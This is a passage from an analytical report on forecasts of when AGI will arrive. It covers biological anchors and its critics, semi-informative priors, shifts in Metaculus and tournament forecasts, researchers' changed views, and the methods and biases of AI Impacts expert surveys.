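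Cotra's full distributions smooth out these steps. According to Epoch AI, they gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the probability by 2036 was 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% in her best guess and 45% with the aggressive inputs. The conservative median was 2090.

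### Davidson's estimate from years of failure

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AGI using almost no information about how AI works. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson treated each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt to build AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each year without AGI is therefore evidence that this chance is low.

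Let *f* be the chance one would have given the first year's attempt, and *n* the number of failures since. In the basic version of the model, the chance of success in the next year is

$$p_{n+1} = \frac{1}{1/f + n}$$

Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for the same kind of problem. That would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in 1957, which is absurd, so Davidson used lower values. Suppose *f* is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The chance of at least one success in the next *k* years is

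$$\frac{k}{1/f + n + k - 1}$$

For the 16 years to the end of 2036, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. It is 8.9% if *f* is 1 in 100, and 1.5% if *f* is 1 in 1,000.

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was higher, at about 8%, partly because he also tried counting attempts by the amount of research work or computation that went into AI development. Both had been growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain many more attempts than the previous 16. Other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

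The method is a useful check on the view that predicting AGI within a couple of decades requires extraordinary evidence, because even this approach gives it a meaningful chance. But the only evidence it uses about AI progress is that AGI has not arrived, so a year with a breakthrough counts the same as a year without one if the amount of effort is the same. It is also very slow to reach high probabilities. In the example with *f* at 1 in 300, the chance does not reach 50% until 2383.

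Epoch AI later compared these two models with three others. One extrapolates the number of major AI discoveries, one estimates when people could simulate a whole human brain, and one uses the long gaps between past transformations of the world economy. Epoch AI had to interpolate some figures, and the models do not all forecast the same event.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
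| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Number of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Whole-brain simulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
| Past economic transformations | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 |

Models based on a detailed analysis of the inputs to a technology give much earlier dates than those based on historical frequencies. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, drew on several such models for his own forecast of transformative AI. He estimated a probability of more than 10% that it would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

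### Objections to biological anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). The blogger Scott Alexander retells the dispute in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, and gives Yudkowsky's argument roughly as follows. People have made such estimates before, and they have always been useless. Two years before AGI arrives, somebody will publish another one that puts it thirty years away. Evolution and AI research also design minds in such different ways that the amount of computation one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs.

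Moravec's record supports Yudkowsky on this point, and Cotra herself had noticed that the comparison with evolution could fail badly. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than animal nervous systems performed in one second of evolution. If the comparison held, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a primitive jellyfish. She took this as a reason to think that engineers could do much better than evolution, so the evolution anchor was more useful as an upper limit than as an estimate.

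Karnofsky defended the report in similar terms in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits. He argued that if developers could train a transformative model by brute force within this century, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AGI will probably arrive by 2100, but it gives little reason to prefer a median of 2050 to one of 2035.

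The brain's speed is also uncertain, and Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of it differed by a factor of 2,000. In Cotra's formula, a higher speed implies a larger model, which needs both more operations per second and more training data. If the true speed is ten times higher than estimated, the training requirement therefore rises by nearly two orders of magnitude, which delays the simple formula's date by about five years.

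The range of possible requirements looked even worse, spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The economist David Roodman, who had reviewed a draft in April 2020, was most critical of its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Averaging rival hypotheses has a drawback, since at most one of them can be right and the weights are only opinions. But each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the simple formula's date by only about two and a half years. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it compounds every year.

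Cotra said in the report that she had spent the least time on one part of that growth rate, algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed a halving time of two or three years instead, because she expected progress to be faster on a narrow, well-defined test than toward a transformative model. With the 16-month figure, the simple formula gives 2043 instead of 2049.

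Yudkowsky had also argued that a new kind of algorithm could make the compute estimates irrelevant. In Alexander's retelling, the Open Philanthropy side of the argument replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress and isn't very sensitive to it. This turned out to be a bad reply. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander cites a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold growth that Alexander attributes to Cotra's model. Algorithms had improved about threefold a year, while she had expected about 1.3-fold. (Her trends for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5, so the 3.6 may include the faster growth she expected before then.)

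With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the simple formula gives 2031. That date has not been tested either, but it shows how much of the forecast depended on inputs other than the biological anchors. Alexander also thinks that the new kind of algorithm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026. Yudkowsky's broader argument has held up better. He expected AGI before 2050 because either existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find better ones.

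The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computation, would continue. This is overstated, because if prices stopped falling in 2020 and the other trends continued, the simple formula would give 2062, a delay of 13 years. nostalgebraist also noticed that little work had gone into the algorithmic forecast, which proved to be the more important criticism.

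Marius Hobbhahn, later of the safety group Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges, which made the final probabilities look more certain than they were. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with answers from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Using the superforecasters' median inputs lowers her probability for 2050 from about 46% to about 20%.

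People could make these criticisms because Cotra had published her inputs. The price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms are all measurable, so anyone can compare her assumptions with what happened. Nobody can yet check the anchors' weights or the necessary horizon length in this way, and nobody can measure the chance that the first year of AI research would have produced AGI, so these remain matters of judgement. Testing has been patchy even where it is possible, and in 2026 Sarma and colleagues still listed independent validation of influential models among the field's gaps.

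### Cotra's update of August 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Epoch AI records her new probabilities as 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050, up from 8% and 47% in the original model. It says her estimate changed mainly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative AI and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough to reach it.

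She was still using the biological anchors model. In the simple formula, moving the date from 2049 to 2040 means cutting the requirement roughly 3,000-fold, the difference between the medium-horizon and short-horizon anchors. Both reasons Epoch AI gives concern what a transformative model would need, the part of the calculation that nobody could measure.

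## 2022 and early 2023: benchmark surprises and the first large shift

A month before Cotra moved her median to 2040, the first results of a forecasting contest showed that experienced forecasters could badly underestimate language models. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had started the contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave a best guess and a probability distribution for the best published score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

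Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH contains problems from competitions for the best American high-school mathematicians, and they are not multiple choice. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. MMLU, the academic test also used in the harder Metaculus question, is multiple choice, and guessing scores 25%. An expert in each subject would score about 90%.

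| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. The actual score was close to the 52% they expected for 2025. The forecasters were more accurate on the other two benchmarks, which tested vision. Models were slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos, and slightly worse at classifying images deliberately altered to cause errors.

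The MATH score came from Minerva, a model that Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have been slightly too high, because the previous record was about 7%. But the forecasters would still have been too pessimistic about the following year, since they expected only 21% by June 2023.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $20 per participant for each year's question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and Minerva's score reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. Steinhardt had found the contest's MATH forecasts surprisingly high, and he thought most of his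 colleagues expected even slower progress.

MATH's creators had also expected slow progress, because they found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. They concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model further on mathematical text. It then had the model write out its reasoning step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. These changes were modest, but the models tested in 2021 had used neither step-by-step reasoning nor voting, so extrapolating from their scores gave little idea of what was possible.

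### The Metaculus dates

Metaculus users were moving their AGI dates at about the same time. Five releases stand out in the year from April 2022:

- In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, the language model on which it later built Minerva. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.
- In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.
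- At the end of June Google published Minerva.
- On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU.

Some of these results were directly relevant to the Metaculus conditions. GPT-4 came close to the 90% average on MMLU that the harder question requires, and Gato made it more plausible that one system could do very different tasks.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the median forecasts from shortly after GPT-4's release and from about a year earlier. The median for weakly general AI fell from October 2042 to January 2026, and the median for the first general system fell from mid-2057 to October 2031. Most of this shift came before ChatGPT, although people often credit ChatGPT with it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the medians were already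 2028 and 2040 by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The date for weakly general AI had therefore fallen by about 14 years before the release, and it fell by only about two more afterwards. The date for the general system fell by about 17 years before the release and by eight or nine afterwards.

It is harder to say how much each release contributed, because the readings are months apart. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament did connect the releases to the changes in forecasts. It wrote that Gato and other new models had surprised Metaculus users, and that the predicted date for weakly general AI had moved six years closer during the year. It also wrote that the date for the general system had moved 15 years closer in a few months, and mentioned the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion alongside language models.

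The full series is below. The 2020 figure for the general system comes from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 50 years away | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
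| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| By 21 December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| By 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | – | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
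| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |

The forecast date for the general system moved later by more than three years during 2025, then moved about eight months earlier by July 2026. Both changes are small compared with the spread of the forecast. In June 2026, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2029 to June 2041.

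The forecast date for weakly general AI, by contrast, has moved later at every reading since 2023, and since December 2024 it has stayed roughly two years away. AI systems improved a great deal in that time, so the delay is most likely due to the question's conditions. A developer has little reason to arrange the required Turing test, or to have a new model explore an Atari game from 1984. Members of one tournament team made the same point about their own, similar question, saying that a system might be able to win the game long before anybody thought it worth proving. The forecast may therefore depend as much on whether anyone will run the tests as on what AI can do.

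80,000 Hours considers the conditions for the general system too strict, because they include assembling a model car, and robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. It also considers them too lax, because a system could meet all of them without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so it would be unable to do most remote jobs.

The number of forecasters on the weakly general question also grew, from about 20 at first to 747 shortly after GPT-4 and 1,554 by December 2024. Some of the change in the median may therefore come from new people with different views rather than from existing forecasters changing their minds. Anyone can join, and people who find AI exciting are more likely to, which would tend to make the dates too early. But this can't easily explain a fall of 17 years in about half a year unless the new participants were very unlike the old ones.

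Metaculus users have a mixed record of forecasting AI. A July 2023 Open Philanthropy analysis summarises two earlier checks. One covered 64 AI questions resolved by July 2021 and found weak and inconclusive evidence that users expected faster progress than occurred. The other, from March 2023, found that users' Brier scores were worse on some AI questions than on Metaculus questions in general.

Some forecasters did better in the second round of Steinhardt's comparison. The best scores as of June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the Metaculus forecasts from July 2022 had been well calibrated on both, as had Steinhardt's own. Hypermind's forecasters again did badly on MMLU. Their median in mid-2022 was 72.5%, and the result was far outside their range. The Metaculus users had learned from the first surprise, but two benchmarks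 are not much evidence, and predicting a test score a year ahead is very different from predicting AGI.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. Participants first made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, argued with people who disagreed and revised their forecasts until 31 October. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

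The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so for distant questions they used a method called reciprocal scoring. A participant earned more if she correctly predicted the median answer of other forecasters considering the same question. If those forecasters are careful, her best approach is to work out what the evidence supports, because they will probably do the same. However, the method does not penalise mistakes that everyone shares.

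Hadshar reports these medians for the two AGI questions. "Advanced AI" means a system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests. The range runs from the year by which AGI has a 5% chance of arriving to the year by which it has a 95% chance.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
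| ... by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| ... by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

Only some of the participants answered these questions. The superforecasters' figures come from about 30 people. The AI experts' figures come from nine people for the advanced AI question and five for the Bostrom question. The column for all experts includes specialists in other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and biological risks.

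Months of discussion did not bring the superforecasters and AI experts into agreement. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers on when advanced AI would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread of the experts' answers grew by 35%. With nine experts, one or two people could have caused that growth. The superforecasters may have converged because they found good arguments or because they deferred to each other.

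One team reported that its members disagreed mainly about how much weight to give to the past couple of years. Members who expected AGI within a decade extrapolated from the latest models, and some of them thought existing methods might need only more computation. Members who expected it much later looked at 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions, including Kurzweil's. They expected AGI to require new ideas, or expected that getting one system to do many difficult things would be much harder than getting separate systems to do them.

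Some forecasters who expected later dates also doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending. Cotra and Piper report that the superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. If spending had levelled off as the participants expected, later dates for AGI would have been more reasonable.

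The participants were also unsure of their own forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Two extra years can hardly explain these gaps, so many of the forecasts probably depended on how the organisers asked the question.

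### Why Samotsvety expected AGI sooner

Samotsvety's members also had excellent records on short-range questions, but their forecasts were very different. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. In January 2023 its averages were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The group described its earlier figures as "a bit lower", which is fair for 2100, but the change for the early 2040s was much larger. Six of the eight members now gave AGI at least a 50% chance before 2040, so the chance by 2042 had risen from about a third to about a half.

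The group gave several reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time on the question, used the latest systems themselves and watched other people build applications with them. They had also heard that Microsoft was discussing investing billions more in OpenAI. The group as a whole now relied more on imagining AI progress year by year and asking what might interrupt it, though some members still gave substantial weight to sceptical estimates like Davidson's, which start from the decades of failure to build AGI.

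The XPT superforecasters' median was 2060, against an average of 2041 for Samotsvety. Differences in definition can explain only a little of this gap. Neither group used the Metaculus conditions, although 80,000 Hours compares them as though both had. Samotsvety's AGI had to pass for a top-5% human with access to experts, which is if anything harder than the XPT's Turing test. Unlike Samotsvety, the XPT also required the Atari game.

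ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably explains more of the difference, but the superforecasters and Samotsvety already disagreed before its release. The superforecasters gave advanced AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, which works out to about 18% by 2042 on a straight line between those points. Samotsvety's forecast for 2042, also made before ChatGPT, was 32%.

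Another likely reason is who took part. The XPT covered pandemics, nuclear war and other risks as well as AI, while Samotsvety's members could choose whether to join a discussion of AI. The group warned that members who found the subject important might have been more likely to join. Most of them had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the danger of power-seeking AI, and they had discussed it section by section over several weeks. They therefore knew the subject better, but had also heard more from people who expected powerful AI soon. Samotsvety said that it had tried to allow for this problem.

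The habits that make someone a superforecaster may also be a handicap in forecasting AGI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), an essay on the website of Nuño Sempere, who contributed to Samotsvety's forecast, points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions about the next few months but might be a bad one over decades. Forecasters who learned the rule from experience may not notice they are using it.

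The essay describes a hypothetical world in which a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting each year. Someone who predicts 2% every year is right, but until a pandemic comes, her record is slightly worse than that of someone who always predicts 0%. Under Brier scoring, where lower is better, she adds 0.0004 to her total each year without a pandemic and he adds nothing. If the first pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, her total is 0.98 and his is 1, so she is ahead by only 0.02. Short-range tournaments therefore do little to show who is good at predicting rare, large changes.

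The limited evidence favours the people who knew more about AI. Steinhardt judged that the XPT's AI experts had forecast the benchmarks better than its superforecasters, although he relied on indirect evidence because the tournament asked about 2024 rather than 2023. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had reached 50% at around the time they were answering. Some of them may not have heard about it, and the experts may have done better because they had, but knowing the latest results is part of forecasting AI well. The pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated the previous 18 months of progress. None of this shows that Samotsvety's AGI dates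 are right, since people can underestimate test scores and still be correct that AGI is far away.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also said that they had been wrong about the timing. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, and that he now thought it might be 20 years or less. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that he had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, but no longer did. On 3 May he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, but without much confidence.

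Hinton's reasons were mostly about how digital networks learn. He had long assumed that the brain learned better than the artificial networks he worked on, and that making them more like the brain would improve them. GPT-4 made him doubt this. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, he said that large language models had up to about a trillion connections and the brain has about 100 trillion, yet the models knew far more facts than any one person. He thought their method of learning might therefore be better than the brain's. Digital systems can also run as many identical copies that learn from different data and share what they learn with each other, while people can share knowledge only slowly, through language.

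These are reasons to think that machines could overtake people, but they don't give a date. A network can store more facts per connection than a brain and still need decades of work before it can reason or plan as well as a person. Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years was a judgement about how quickly researchers would solve the remaining problems, and he did not claim to have calculated it.

Bengio described his new view to a US Senate committee on 25 July 2023. Cotra and Piper quote him as saying that he and many others "have been surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". He told the senators that leading researchers, himself included, had thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He worried most about the possibility that it would arrive in about five years, because that would leave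 too little time to prepare.

Cotra and Piper also quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and said the progress had caught him completely off guard. Such statements are good evidence that well-informed people were surprised, but they are hard to check as forecasts. Hinton gave no probability for his range and no test for when a machine has become smarter than people. Bengio's old and new ranges overlap, since AGI in 2060 would be consistent with both. The clearest change in his view was that he no longer ruled out AGI in the next few years.

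## What surveys of AI researchers recorded from 2016 to 2024

Hinton and Bengio are two of thousands of AI researchers, and reporters are more likely to notice a famous scientist who changes his mind than one who doesn't. AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group four times, using nearly the same questions. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 and 2024 it added three more conferences and a journal.

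The last two columns below show the years by which respondents' pooled answers give a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, and FAOL, which covers every occupation.

| Fieldwork | Invited | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | above 15% | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | about 4,271 | 17% | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 20,066 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
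| December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 2,052 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 survey has two HLMI dates because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) first reported a wait of 36.6 years, ending in 2059, while Grace and colleagues later gave 2060. The 2023 response rate is based only on the 18,459 working email addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2024 results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on them, says the analysis covers 1,580 of the 2,052 respondents because the rest were invited by mistake.

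Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 37. Six years had passed, so the predicted date moved only about two years earlier. The wait then fell to 24 years in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The largest change came in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The change in 2023 was probably not due to sampling chance. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who had named years, and a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. The addition of new conferences doesn't explain it either, since the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

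Metaculus users shortened their timelines before the researchers did. Most of the drop in their predicted dates came before ChatGPT's release, while the researchers' predicted date had barely changed by the summer 2022 survey. Gato was already public when that survey opened on 12 June, and Google published Minerva while it was running. Many respondents may not have heard of these results yet, or may have thought they had little to do with machines that can do every task.

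### How thousands of answers become one year

The 2023 survey could report 2047 even if no respondent named that year. Half of the people who received the HLMI question estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person thus supplied three points on a curve of probability against time.

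The analysts then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard curve for waiting times, with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The probability that the event happens within *t* years is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

where Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. If the person gave probabilities *p*ᵢ at times *t*ᵢ, the analysts chose the *k* and *θ* that minimise

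$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(p_i - F(t_i)\right)^2$$

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers in 2023 as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. For a respondent who gave those answers, the best-fitting curve has a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5 years. It gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, all within one percentage point of the answers. The curve also gives probabilities that the respondent never stated, such as 24% within 10 years.

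The analysts then average the curves' probabilities for each year. The 2023 forecast for HLMI is the average of 1,714 curves and reaches 50% in 2047. Averaging respondents' dates directly would not work, because a few gave enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. The choice of a gamma curve mattered least, although some of the fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through a respondent's three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three answers exactly barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

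Two other changes had a much larger effect. He used the median of people's probabilities for each year instead of the mean, which the original analysis had used, and he pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

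His FAOL date for the original method is six years earlier than the published 2116, a small difference on such a flat curve. The curve takes 733 years to rise from 50% to 80%, and at that average slope, a change of two percentage points moves the date by almost 50 years. The curve is steeper near 50%, so the real effect is smaller, but the 48-year fall in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 may still reflect a modest change in opinion.

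The curve is flat because respondents disagreed strongly. For 2080 and 2100, many gave FAOL a probability near zero and many others gave a probability near 100%. The average of two such groups stays close to 50% for a long time. The median follows the larger group, so it rises more steeply once believers outnumber doubters. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was the better choice, and he found nothing that settled the question.

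He pooled the two questions mainly because readers were ignoring FAOL. Among the first 20 papers he found that cited the survey, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the seventh also gave the later FAOL date. Pooling stops people from choosing the date they prefer, but the resulting date of 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers. His other recommendation, which is easier to accept, is to report two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and show how widely people differed. For 2048, the middle half of respondents' answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

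The published graphs can make researchers seem to agree more than they did. They show a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, and this interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered. The narrower interval means that the average was estimated more precisely, not that respondents agreed more. *2022 ai expert survey results* remarks that someone basically endorsed almost every combination of date and probability in the 2022 survey.

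### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

The median answers from 2023 show how people who named years came to expect HLMI sooner (in 17 years) than people who gave probabilities (in 34 years). The median respondent who named years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 20 years. The fitted curve from the example above gives 24%, 50% and 82% after 10, 20 and 40 years, while people who gave probabilities for those periods had medians of 10%, 30% and 50%.

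The same thing happened with narrower questions. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. Others gave the probability that machines would be able to do this by 2043. Their median was 50%, so about half of them put the chance at 50% or less. AI Impacts had also found the effect in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues don't offer a cause. Respondents may take a question about the next 40 years as a sign that a wait of that length is reasonable.

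To account for the effect of wording, the surveys give each version of the question to half the respondents and combine the answers. This keeps the comparison between years fair, though it doesn't show which version is closer to what people believe. The shift in 2023 was also larger than the effect of wording in one sense, because even the group with the longer estimate gave 34 years, less than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

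The gap between tasks and occupations is wider and harder to explain. It was 75 years in 2016, about 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey still don't know why it is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording account for part of it.

The HLMI question's assumption that science continues without major disruption can't by itself account for much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In 2023, the median probability was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50 years. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect a major disruption with a probability of about 80% (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), and few people are that pessimistic about the future of science.

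The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had considered particular jobs, thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and predicted when that would happen. Someone who has just named the job she thinks is hardest to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who is asked only a general question about tasks. AI Impacts could test this by asking some respondents about FAOL first.

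Part of the gap may also come from respondents confusing feasibility with adoption. The FAOL question includes an instruction to ignore adoption, yet Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional reviewers can read it that way, some respondents probably did too. But the HLMI question includes the same instruction, so this confusion explains the gap only if the word "occupation" makes people more likely to forget it.

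Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This gives the earlier date limited support, because the projection treats each area separately, while HLMI requires machines that can do everything more cheaply than people.

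Because the surveys' wording stayed nearly the same, changes between them are more informative than any single date. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved a year or two earlier, while the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later, so those two surveys give little evidence of a trend. Both forecasts moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

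### The people who did not answer

In 2022, 2023 and 2024, more than four in five of the invited researchers did not take part, and their views may differ from participants' views. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, saying that a 15% response rate is fairly normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested that the rate should be around 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

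AI Impacts also tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, the team offered payment to 1,003 researchers and none to another 1,003, then compared the response rates and offered everyone $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few people left because they disliked the questions.

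Some groups still responded less often than others. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, women at about 66%, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia at 84%. The last group matters most for the dates because its members expected HLMI significantly sooner in 2016, 2022 and 2023 than those who had studied in North America, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

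People with a strong interest in advanced AI could have biased the result if they were more likely to respond. But only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample. The same figure is also a reason to give the forecasts less weight, because most respondents were experts in machine learning who had spent little time on the question. Most of Grace's other checks are weaker evidence about the dates because they concern answers about human extinction, where people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

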